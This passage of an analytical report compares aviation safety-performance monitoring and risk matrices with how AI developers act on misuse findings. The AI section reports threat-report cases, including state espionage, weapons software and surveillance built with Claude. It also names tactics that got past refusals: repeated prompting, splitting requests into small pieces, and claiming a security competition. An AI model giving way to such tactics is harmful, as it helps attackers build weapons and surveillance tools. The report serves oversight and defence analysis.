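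Slow deterioration can also pass unnoticed, because each period's bad results become part of the next period's baseline. Suppose the first airline's rates rise by half a point every six months, with the same scatter from month to month. In the first half-year after the baseline they are 12.5, 10.5, 14.5, 11.5, 13.5 and 12.5, all below the higher trigger of 14.6. The airline then recalculates, and that trigger rises to 15.1. The worst month in the next half-year is 15, again just below the trigger. After four years the average rate is 16, a third higher than at the start, and no month has crossed the higher trigger. Two months in each half-year have crossed the lower one, compared with one in a stable period, but a busy analyst could easily put that down to chance.

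Snook's practical drift could produce data like these. The airline can protect itself with little effort by keeping its original baseline on the chart beside the current one. If the original trigger of 14.6 had stayed in place, the month at 15 would have exceeded it within the first year.

The method does not work for rare events. An airline that had 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 runway excursions in the past five years has a mean of 0.2 and an SD of 0.4, so its triggers are 0.6 and 1.0. One excursion next year would equal the higher trigger but not exceed it. It would exceed the lower trigger, but so would any excursion, so that trigger adds no information beyond the excursion itself. An airline with no excursions in five years has a mean and SD of zero, so its first excursion would exceed both triggers, even though a second excursion at the other airline would not exceed the higher one.

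ICAO deals with rare events by combining data from a whole region or a segment of the industry, and KCAA suggests that small operators pool their data. A single airline should probably investigate every excursion and use triggers only for the events that precede excursions.

ICAO itself has doubts about triggers. It says they were designed for purely technical systems, such as engine monitoring, where sensors supply plenty of reliable measurements. It calls triggers "arguably less relevant" where people interact with technology and procedures, and it puts every SMS in that category. Annex 19 does not require a trigger for each indicator. The manual's fifth edition may revise the method. According to IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, ICAO postponed the edition to the first half of 2026 and was working to have it ready before Amendment 2 applies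 in November.

### Numbers that people can change

The airline's data so far have come from flight recorders, which register an unstable approach whether or not the crew reports it. Many other indicators depend on staff reports, and the number of reports can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety. ICAO calls this reporting bias. For example, staff may report less after a change in how they work, until they have fully accepted it. They may report too much after a change in the legal protection of reports.

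Reporting bias makes it especially hard to check a new control, because the control itself changes how people work. If the airline had judged its notice by voluntary reports, a fall in reports in June could have meant that approaches had improved or that pilots were unwilling to admit ignoring the notice. The gap between reports and actual events can be large, as it was in May, when pilots reported few of the unstable approaches. ICAO accepts indicators based on reports but wants organisations to use them judiciously. Comparing them with flight data, where both exist, seems the obvious precaution.

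Managers can distort an indicator too, particularly once they have set a target for it. In ICAO's example of a target, an organisation had 100 runway excursions per million movements (take-offs and landings) in 2018 and wants to halve that rate by 2022, with yearly limits of 78, 64 and 55 on the way to 50. It meets the target in 2019. In 2020 it misses, and excursions also exceed the trigger in two consecutive reporting periods, so managers know they need to do more. A target used like this is helpful and, unlike a trigger based on recent history, a limit fixed in 2018 does not move when performance deteriorates.

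The trouble is that people can meet a target without making anything safer. ICAO is most explicit about safety reports. If an airline aims for no more than a certain number, staff may stop reporting, and if it aims for at least a certain number, they may report trivia. The manual also warns that:

- managers may pursue the number instead of the improvement, especially if their pay depends on it;
- departments may argue over who is responsible for a missed target;
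- people may relax once they have met the target and stop looking for improvements.

Even an indicator based on flight data can improve just because its definition has changed. An airline under pressure to reduce unstable approaches could decide that an aircraft need only be stable by 500 feet instead of 1,000. The rate of unstable approaches would fall immediately, even though every crew flew exactly as before. The lower height might make operational sense, but the airline could not then treat the fall as evidence that its training works.

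Leading indicators can have a milder form of the same problem. An airline can reach 100 per cent on a pilot training indicator with a short online course and stay there for years. ICAO advises organisations to consider replacing an indicator that always gives the same value, since it is unlikely to help with decisions. Where a sensible target is hard to set, ICAO suggests watching the trend instead.

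### The end of the "acceptable level of safety performance"

Before Amendment 2, Annex 19 relied more heavily on targets. Each State had to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its civil aviation system. The manual defined this level in terms of indicators and targets, and the State was to achieve it through its State safety programme, the government's counterpart to an SMS. Service providers had to verify their safety performance against their own indicators and targets.

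The States found their half of this very hard to carry out. *Challenges with the Implementation of the Concept of Acceptable Level of Safety* (2018), a paper for an ICAO conference by Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union's members and others, explains why. A State can say whether one indicator has met its target. It is harder to say whether missing one target out of six, or three out of six, makes its aviation system as a whole unacceptable. The State could give some indicators more weight than others, but then it has to justify the weights. It must also decide whether to excuse a result caused by something outside its control.

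Some States had avoided these questions by choosing a single measure, such as the number of accidents or deaths. This was clear, but it required a government to announce how many accidents it considered acceptable, which was predictably difficult politically. Others held regular management reviews, in which officials looked at the indicators, targets and triggers together and asked whether their safety measures had worked. The paper conceded that these reviews still did not establish what level was acceptable. It asked ICAO to review the concept and suggested that it might avoid the word "acceptable".

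Amendment 2 resulted from a review that the conference recommended. ICAO says it replaced the acceptable level with "more foundational" provisions because of the challenges States had faced. A State must now establish indicators to measure the safety performance of its aviation system and its progress towards its objectives, with qualitative means where needed and targets "where appropriate". It no longer has to combine these measures into a single judgement.

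ICAO no longer requires service providers, such as airlines, to verify their performance against targets. *Annex 19 Amendment 2 Proposals* (Chakib, 2023), a set of slides by an ICAO regional officer, describes the purpose as a focus on the process of managing safety performance. Airlines now have the three duties in the rewritten element 3.1 instead. A presentation by the Arab Civil Aviation Organization (ACAO, 2023) listed these duties in the same words in April 2023, so the consultation that followed did not change the wording. Airlines may still set targets, and the Annex refers them to the manual for guidance on using them appropriately.

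The change is probably an improvement, because an airline can no longer cite a list of met targets as proof that it is safe. But it also makes evasion easier in one respect, because an airline whose objective is "fewer runway excursions" can claim progress after a lucky year, whereas missing a target of 64 was unambiguous. Much now depends on whether airlines choose indicators that could show they are failing. ICAO says the change will take years, partly because meaningful indicators, and data to support them, are hard to find.

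ICAO's Annex 19 still defines safety as a state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". An indicator can show that unstable approaches have risen from 12 to 16 per 1,000 landings, but someone has to decide whether 12 was acceptable.

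## What do AI developers do with misuse findings now?

An airline can chart its unstable approaches month by month, but outsiders have no comparable data on the misuse of AI systems. They have threat reports, in which a developer describes people it caught using its models to do harm. The newest large one is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in September 2026. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm, from cyber attacks and fraud to weapons development. Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so readers can't calculate a rate of misuse from them. But the cases give some idea of what a developer does after it finds misuse.

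On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic describes the work in six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. "Disrupt" means banning the accounts, and "strengthen" means using the findings to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards. This goes further than the hypothetical developer that banned the payroll thief and left everything else alone. But Anthropic does not mention two of the airline's steps: reassessing the risk, and checking later whether the improved safeguard works. It may well do both and not mention them, because the page is only a short public description.

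### How developers find misuse, and what a ban achieves

Developers learn of misuse much as the airline learned of its bad approaches, through automated screening and reports from people. Anthropic relies on detection tools, its own enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. In May 2026 its biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research (genetic changes that give an organism new or stronger properties) on the chikungunya virus. As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request. Anthropic still investigated, partly because a military institute was to do the work. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in regions Anthropic does not serve covert access to AI models. An airline follows the same principle when it investigates a go-around even though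 the crew did everything right.

Outside leads also prompt investigations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) reports that a lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to investigate a scam operation in Cambodia that combined investment, romance and gambling frauds with the impersonation of police. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how social media posts led its investigators to a supposed research institute with a "sovereignty" index that portrayed Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

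In all these cases the developer banned the accounts, which it can do quickly, but a ban does not always stop the harm. According to Anthropic, the operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. In Mali, a single subscriber had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local AI models, so the ban ended the subscriber's development work with Claude but did not stop the surveillance.

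The Malian case is the most troubling of these because no later improvement to Claude's safeguards can undo it. An airline that discovers a bad procedure can withdraw it, but an AI developer sometimes learns that its system has already helped make something the developer does not control. The finding can then only help prevent the next case.

### What changes besides the accounts?

In case after case, Anthropic writes that it has incorporated its findings into its safeguards. This can mean at least two things, and the wording often doesn't make clear which. Sometimes the company has learned to recognise a particular actor who might return, for instance by tracking their digital signatures, which resembles monitoring one pilot. At other times it has changed a safeguard that applies to every user, which is closer to changing the crosswind limit.

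Anthropic is more informative about safeguards that failed. In three linked cases of Chinese domestic surveillance, it admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". In one case, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied over many sessions. With one Iranian actor, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective when the actor broke the work into smaller pieces. These admissions are the closest thing in the report to the airline's audit of its notice to crews, because they concern a control in real use and identify the conditions under which it fails. Anthropic says it is using the surveillance findings to develop new safeguards and train its models.

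A single case may mislead, so patterns across many cases should count for more. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that dangerous actors now differ from the rest in how well they orchestrate the work, and no longer in their technical skill. It then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and extended its automated detections to cover the warning signs from the analysis. This result would be a reason to rewrite any risk register entry that still ranked attackers by their technical training, as the hypothetical developer's did with its small-time fraudster.

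OpenAI publishes more often but discloses less about its safeguards. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, that posed as ordinary people on social media. In this report and the August report on the Russian institute, OpenAI explains who the operators probably were, what they asked ChatGPT for and how far their posts spread. Neither report mentions a change to a safeguard or a threat model. The June report does contain some evidence on how a control performed. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. When asked to propose a system for monitoring public opinion online, it gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

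OpenAI grades influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. The June campaigns were in the lowest category and the Russian institute at the lower end of the third. An operation in Latin America followed in October, and OpenAI put it in the fifth category, its highest rating for any campaign it has disrupted, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* (2026). These ratings shouldn't be used as an indicator, because three reports on selected cases don't make a trend and the scale measures a campaign's reach, not the performance of ChatGPT's safeguards. The Latin American operation ran a research centre whose local staff apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence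 ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that much of the centre's output appeared to be the employees' own research. Better safeguards in ChatGPT would have done little to prevent that research.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) makes a broader claim, that every operation the company disrupts "enables us to refine our defenses". This is plausible, and it may be true of every case since. But the sentence doesn't specify what changed, and a company could write it after rebuilding a classifier or after only holding a meeting.

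Google's threat intelligence group reports on misuse of the company's Gemini models. In November 2025 it described an actor who got past Gemini's refusals by claiming to be in a security competition, and said Google had used the case to strengthen its classifiers and the model. This is a little more specific than OpenAI's statement because it links a particular weakness to the two things Google strengthened in response. The group did not say whether the same excuse still works.

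### Three findings, followed as far as the public record goes

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations, and broke into a few. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. It spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned the accounts and warned affected organisations. It said it had also expanded its detection and developed better classifiers.

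Ten months later Anthropic wrote that this way of operating had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". The classifiers of 2025 may have failed, or they may have stopped many attacks while the number of attempts grew faster. A safety manager would want to know which, but could not tell from a collection of notable cases.

Better evidence about a newer model comes from an adversary. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, by collecting its answers. According to Anthropic, they gave up after the model's cyber safeguards degraded their results. They then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. This was a rather good test of Fable's safeguards, since the people testing them badly wanted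 to get through. It also suggests that the risk had moved to other models. An airline that corrected a procedure only for its newest aircraft would similarly leave its older fleet exposed, although aviation hazards don't move to the older aircraft in response.

#### Weapons software

The trail is more complete for conventional weapons. Anthropic describes six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them the actors built software for weapons, including a guided rocket that the Yemeni group test-fired, apparently without success. The other two concerned procurement and intelligence gathering. Anthropic calls this a new category of misuse since its report of November 2025, and it has made three changes around it:

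- It launched new classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons.
- Its Frontier Red Team, which tests what the models can do, built new evaluations of weapons development and of finding people from fragments of information.
- It rewrote the rules for users.

The third change is the easiest to trace to the findings. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that the new text draws on patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, and refers to the September report. BusinessToday's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the weapons rules now explicitly cover guidance and control software and the arming of drones. The Yemeni group wrote guidance software, and one of the Russian groups was building an armed drone swarm. The Russian group began that work in mid-May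 and the rules apply from 12 November, so that finding could have made it into the rules within about six months, compared with the five months the hypothetical airline needed to settle its problem.

A rule is a weak control against such people, because a more precise clause is unlikely to stop someone who hides his location and identity to build a rocket. Anthropic says that most of the changes clarify what it already prohibited, and it had banned the weapons builders under the old text. The new wording probably helps reviewers by making it clearer what to look for. The classifiers matter more, but Anthropic says only that it launched them "recently", and its account of the weapons cases gives no figures on how well they work.

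The new evaluations may be the most useful of the three. They show models making consistent progress on simulated weapons and intelligence tasks, and Anthropic can repeat them on each new model. A misuse finding has led to new tests, which is one way to make sure the people planning the next release hear about the case.

#### Biology

Anthropic's five biology cases raise a different problem, because in some of them the control worked as intended. The company built its biological classifier to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could have catastrophic effects. Two of the cases involved researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes. The classifier let nearly all of this work through. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, but their work could be used to develop poisons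 as well as painkillers.

An audit that checked only whether the classifier worked as specified would have passed it, because the flaw was in the assumption about whom it had to stop. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot be the only safeguard here, since it cannot reliably infer a user's intent from highly technical requests. The company argues that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access programmes, in which users must show who they are and the company keeps enough data to detect misuse. These are the published cases that come closest to a finding that changes a threat model.

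Anthropic attributes the stronger biological safeguards on its recent models to evaluations that could no longer rule out that the models would assist dangerous research. It does not attribute them to these five cases, so the cases may not have led to the change. Trusted access also has a weakness. The people involved were working scientists, and a credential check might have admitted several of them if they had lived elsewhere.

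In another biology case, a researcher working on bird flu could get no help with the dangerous part from Anthropic's stronger models, and did everything with two of its weakest. Anthropic takes this as proof that the safeguards work, and estimates that the weaker models gave limited, largely clerical help. That is a fair defence of putting the strictest controls on the most capable systems, but it depends on the estimate being right and staying right as the cheapest models improve.

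The table sets out how far each trail goes in Anthropic's published accounts of the cases.

| Link in the loop | Espionage campaign | Weapons software | Biology research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and bans | Public | Public | Public |
| Revised view of the threat | Public: the method has spread to all kinds of actors | Public: a new category of misuse | Public: stopping novices is not enough |
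| Changed safeguard | Public in general terms | Public: classifiers, evaluations, clearer rules | Trusted access recommended; other changes in general terms |
| Check on the change | Indirect, from Zhipu's retreat | No result given | Partial: Anthropic noticed the banned operator's return |
| Who approved the change, and when they will review it | Not given | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI and Anthropic also announced changes after their own AI agents intruded into other organisations' systems in mid-2026. Those intrusions were system failures rather than customer misuse, more like an engine failing than a passenger tampering with it. The developer runs the agents and can stop them without finding out who a stranger is or what they want. We can therefore infer little from these changes about whether a report from the abuse team would reach the same decision makers.

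### Does a finding reach the formal risk assessment?

Anthropic formally assesses catastrophic risks separately from its threat reports. It does so in Risk Reports, which it publishes under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework now at version 3.4. The latest, issued on 14 August 2026, covers Anthropic's models, mitigations and plans for each category of risk. A Risk Report is probably the nearest public equivalent of an airline's hazard register, but it concentrates on the most serious risks, while an airline's register also includes lesser hazards such as a late descent. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic found a network of dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Despite the scale of this fraud, there is no reason to expect it in a report on catastrophic risks.

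A changed view of a threat can lead Anthropic to revise a threshold publicly. In July 2026, it changed its threshold for automated research and development "to better track the threat model of concern". However, that threshold concerns AI that does AI research, and the reason given was the threat model, not something a customer did.

Other documents come closer to a written return path. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) commits the company to updating its rules "as we learn about unanticipated risks". Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind may update its safety cases (its arguments that a model is safe enough to release) and its mitigations if monitoring after release makes that necessary. ICAO's manual also uses the word "may". Neither company's document is as binding as the American aviation rule on ineffective controls. OpenAI has a comparable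 document, the Preparedness Framework, but does not mention it in its June or August threat report.

None of this shows that developers fail to reassess their risks. In April 2026 Anthropic recorded that it had completed a "comprehensive internal report" on how new rules for retaining data could improve its safeguards. Outsiders know about this report only because the company had made it a public goal. They do not know what is in it, or whether it influenced the September argument that some data retention is necessary to detect misuse. Anthropic may have completed other reviews without announcing them, and so may OpenAI and Google.

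Developers also have a good reason to withhold some information, one that airlines mostly lack. A precise account of what a classifier now catches would help the people it is meant to stop. But a developer could disclose that a particular case led it to review a threat model, when it did so, and whether it later tested the new safeguard, without giving an attacker anything useful. Until developers publish at least that much, a reader cannot distinguish a working loop from a well-run abuse team whose findings lead only to the next classifier update.

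### What the new laws require

Three sets of rules now require parts of the loop, mainly for severe harm. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary means of complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it must monitor their riskiest models after release and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and up to fifteen days for other kinds of harm. Developers must also update a model's risk report if they have reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, which a serious incident or near miss can give them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The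 largest must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain what would trigger an update. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The European code comes closest to the American aviation rule because it links evidence from use to a review of the risk assessment. The two state laws define incidents around catastrophic risk, physical injury and loss of control, so the hypothetical developer whose model helped to rob small firms' payrolls would probably not have to report the thefts under either.

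## Does a probability and severity matrix suit deliberate misuse?

An AI developer that updates its risk report after a serious incident has to judge how large the risk now is. Most airlines use a risk matrix (a grid of probability and severity) to judge risk, and ICAO's manual contains an example that a developer could quickly copy. The matrix would work reasonably well for everyday fraud, but few people would want to defend the rating it gave to the worst kinds of misuse.

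### ICAO's example matrix

The assessor first chooses one of five levels of probability. Four of ICAO's five descriptions combine a forecast with a remark about the past:

| Value | Level | Forecast | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Frequent | Likely, many times | Has happened frequently |
| 4 | Occasional | Likely, sometimes | Has happened infrequently |
| 3 | Remote | Unlikely but possible | Has happened rarely |
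| 2 | Improbable | Very unlikely | Not known to have happened |
| 1 | Extremely improbable | Almost inconceivable | None given |

The assessor then chooses a level of severity, with the worst foreseeable situation in mind. The levels run from A, catastrophic (such as multiple deaths), through B, hazardous (such as serious injury or major equipment damage), C, major, and D, minor, to E, negligible. The number and the letter together form an index, and each index belongs to one of three bands:

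| Probability | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 4 | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3 | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| 2 | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1 | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

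If a risk is intolerable, the organisation must reduce it immediately or stop the activity. If the risk is tolerable, the activity can continue because of the controls in place, though a manager may have to accept the risk formally. An acceptable risk needs no further work.

In ICAO's worked example, the assessor rates a risk as occasional (4) and hazardous (B). The index 4B is intolerable, so the organisation has to lower the probability, the severity or both. One step on either scale is enough, because 3B and 4C are both tolerable.

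### A catastrophe that has never happened

Suppose the hypothetical AI developer considers whether someone could use its model to sabotage a city's water supply and kill many people. The severity is clearly A. As far as the developer knows, nobody has done this with an AI model, and ICAO explains "improbable" as "not known to have occurred", so the assessor chooses level 2. The index is 2A, which is tolerable, so the developer can release the model once a manager accepts the risk.

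A year later someone does it, once. The event has now happened "rarely", so the probability rises to level 3 and the index to 3A, which is intolerable. The developer must act immediately or withdraw the model. Yet the model hasn't changed since the day before, and the number of people willing and able to misuse it may not have changed either. The developer now knows more about the risk, but only because many people died.

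Raising the score after a first attack is reasonable, because an attack is evidence. But for catastrophic outcomes, the rating changes from tolerable to intolerable only when the first catastrophe happens, so an assessor who relies on the historical descriptions will never rate the risk intolerable in time to prevent it.

A clean record is good evidence of safety only if it is long. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, an observer who has seen none in some period can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about three per period. Ten million flights without a particular failure therefore suggest a rate below about three in ten million flights. Six months without a catastrophic misuse suggest only a rate below about six a year, which is not reassuring when even one would be unacceptable. The developer's next model may also be more capable, in which case those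 six months are weak evidence about its risk.

Mature industries calculate the risk of their rarest disasters instead of relying on past accidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the FAA's limit for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. They must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Manufacturers can't confirm that rate by waiting for failures, so engineers have to work it out from the ways parts can fail. American nuclear operators must similarly show that the risk of reactor failure is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year (Behrens and Özcan, *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*).

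ICAO does present its tables as examples to adapt, and it tells organisations to consider the quality of the data behind a rating. A careful assessor could also choose level 3 for the water supply, since "unlikely to occur, but possible" describes it well. But the decision to release or withhold the model would then depend on which half of a description the assessor gives more weight.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

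Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, doubts that matrices can rank even ordinary risks properly. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. He also showed that:

- very different risks can receive the same rating;
- two people can give the same risk opposite ratings;
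- the ratings are not a sound basis for dividing a budget;
- a smaller risk can receive a higher rating than a larger one.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of such a misranking, in which an assessor rates two fuel leaks under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency. Since a single ounce is negligible, the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. But the first leak spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. A developer would make the same mistake if it rated the network of fake dating profiles by the loss to one victim, without accounting for the 25,000 people the network reached.

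A better choice of categories can reduce such errors but not eliminate them. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why geometrically. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, all combinations with the same risk lie on a downward-sloping curve. The cells of a matrix have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve has to cut through them.

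ICAO's example shows this effect if we treat both scales as running from 0 to 1 in five equal steps. A risk with probability 0.58 and severity 0.78 falls in cell 3B, which is tolerable, while a risk with probability 0.42 and severity 0.82 falls in 3A, which is intolerable. Multiplying probability by severity gives about 0.45 for the first and 0.34 for the second, so the tolerable risk is the larger one.

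The example does meet Cox's minimum requirement that every risk in the top band exceed every risk in the bottom one. With the same equal steps, the smallest intolerable risk is 0.32 and the largest acceptable one is 0.16. The matrix therefore separates the worst risks from the least serious, but it is unreliable for the twelve cells in between.

Cox's most damaging result is that a matrix can rank risks less accurately than a coin toss when their probability falls as their severity rises. Suppose a matrix has only four cells, "high" starts at 0.5 on both scales, and probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 counts as medium because one of its ratings is high, but multiplying the two gives only 0.065. A risk with a probability of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 counts as low, though its product is 0.14. With these numbers, every medium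 risk is smaller than every low one.

This pattern is common, because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents. AI misuse probably follows it too, with many petty frauds and very few attempts at mass murder. But the problem may be smaller in practice than the theory suggests. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on Canadian data about infections in donated blood, where the more severe infections were much rarer. The matrix never placed a real infection in a higher band than one that posed a larger risk. It misranked risks only when they added artificial data points. However, the lowest band contained risks that differed by a factor of a thousand.

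That last weakness matters more for AI than for aviation. ICAO's level A begins at multiple deaths, and the number of people on board limits the death toll of most air accidents. An engineered disease has no such limit, so an attack that kills three people and one that kills three million would both be rated A.

### When the attacker chooses

A matrix also treats probability as a property of the hazard, as it is for a crosswind. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) warns that this approach can give ambiguous or mistaken estimates when the threat is an intelligent opponent. The analyst should instead work out how the attacker would best respond to each possible defence, and choose a defence accordingly.

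Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail, so he chooses the third. The ranking is wrong because the attacker used it, even if the experts were skilled and unbiased.

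Secrecy does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can afford one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has 60 per cent. An undefended success kills a million people. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or divide the defences, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000. A conventional analyst predicts that the attacker will choose B and defends only against B. Whether this is wise depends on what the attacker can find out before he acts. Brown and Cox's numbers imply these expected deaths:

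| What the attacker can find out first | Defend against B only | Divide the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change his choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, the attacker learns that B will fail in 40 per cent of cases and switches to A, which is undefended. In the third row, he uses A whenever he knows it will work. If the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss, which here means dividing the defences.

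AI developers are usually in one of the lower two rows, because anyone with an account can test a safeguard before committing to a plan. Any probability in the risk register is therefore valid only for the current safeguards and what attackers currently know about them. When a developer strengthens one safeguard, it should also reassess the risks that safeguard does not cover.

### What a matrix is still good for

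Krisper wants organisations to abandon matrices for fully quantitative methods. Cox reaches the milder conclusion that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. Vatanpour and colleagues likewise want matrices to inform decisions but not drive them.

Despite these criticisms, a matrix still works fairly well for triage and for settling who may accept a risk. An abuse team with hundreds of cases a week cannot model each one, and a rough two-minute rating is enough to decide which to open first. A matrix also makes it easy to apply Annex 19's rule on which managers may accept a risk. At an AI developer, an analyst might close an acceptable case, the head of safeguards might accept a tolerable one, and only the chief executive could allow an intolerable one to continue for a few days. If a case is rated one cell too low, the person who receives it can still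 escalate it.

A matrix also avoids implying that its users know more than they do, as long as they don't do arithmetic with its ratings. Krisper points out that multiplying a "high" of 3 by a "moderate" of 2 gives a meaningless 6. ICAO makes this harder by combining a number with a letter, as in 4B, instead of using two numbers.

### How close did it come?

Europe's aviation authorities rate occurrences in a way that depends less on how often something has happened. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the European Risk Classification Scheme, which has applied since January 2021. The assessor ignores the actual outcome and judges the worst accident the event was likely to become and how many defences still stood between the event and that accident.

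The answer to the first question is a letter, based on the type of accident and the number of possible deaths. For the second question, the scheme lists eight barriers in order and gives each a weight. The assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the event and adds its weight to those of the later barriers that remained effective. The sum, from 0 to 18, converts to a score from 0 to 9, where 0 means the accident happened.

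Consider two unstable approaches at the coastal airport that both ended without injury or damage. One crew went around, and the other landed late and braked just in time. Assume that an overrun could have killed 20 to 100 people, which gives severity S, and that all the later barriers would have worked.

| Barrier | Weight | Crew goes around | Crew lands late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Not counted | Not counted |
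| 2. Tactical planning | 2 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 | 2 (stopped it) | Not counted |
| 5. Warning systems | 3 | 3 | Not counted |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | 1 | 1 (stopped it) |
| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8. Low energy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | 8 | 3 |
| Result | | S4, elevated risk | S2, high risk |

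The scheme also gives each result a number, so that authorities can add up many events. S4 counts as 50 and S2 as 5,000, so the scale treats the late landing as a hundred times as serious as the go-around, although an accident count would include neither. The factor is a convention, not a measurement, but it lets many small events add up to a large one, which a matrix cannot do.

The scheme's accident types include "security", meaning unlawful interference with aviation, so European authorities can already apply the scheme to deliberate acts. An AI developer could list the model's refusal, the classifier, account monitoring, the investigator and the victim's own defences as barriers. The chikungunya request would score as fairly remote from harm, because the classifier stopped it and other barriers remained. The payroll thief got past the model and the classifier, leaving only the investigator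 and the victims' own defences.

Nobody has the experience to set the scheme's weights for AI. A person who has defeated one barrier may also have learned how to defeat the next, so the remaining barriers may be weaker than they look. And the scheme can only score events that have happened, so it is useful after a failed attempt to poison a water supply but not if nobody has tried.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

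Aviation security deals with deliberate harm, and its risk assessments separately consider who might attack and how likely they are to try (threat), how far existing defences would let them succeed (vulnerability), and the harm that would follow (consequence). Fewer details are public than for safety management, because ICAO restricts access to its *Aviation Security Manual*.

The US Department of Homeland Security uses the same three components for terrorism in general. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called this a "philosophically suitable framework". It endorsed treating risk as some function of the three, which is compatible with Cox's objection to simply multiplying them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor* adds that past frequencies are of limited use against opponents who invent new attacks.

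Separating the three components is useful for a misuse finding even without numbers. The payroll case contradicted three register entries that correspond closely to them: the expected attacker (threat), the classifier (vulnerability) and the likely losses (consequence). A matrix would have merged the first two into one probability. The developer could then have improved the classifier, lowered the whole rating and overlooked that its idea of the attacker was still wrong.

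### Quantitative models of AI misuse

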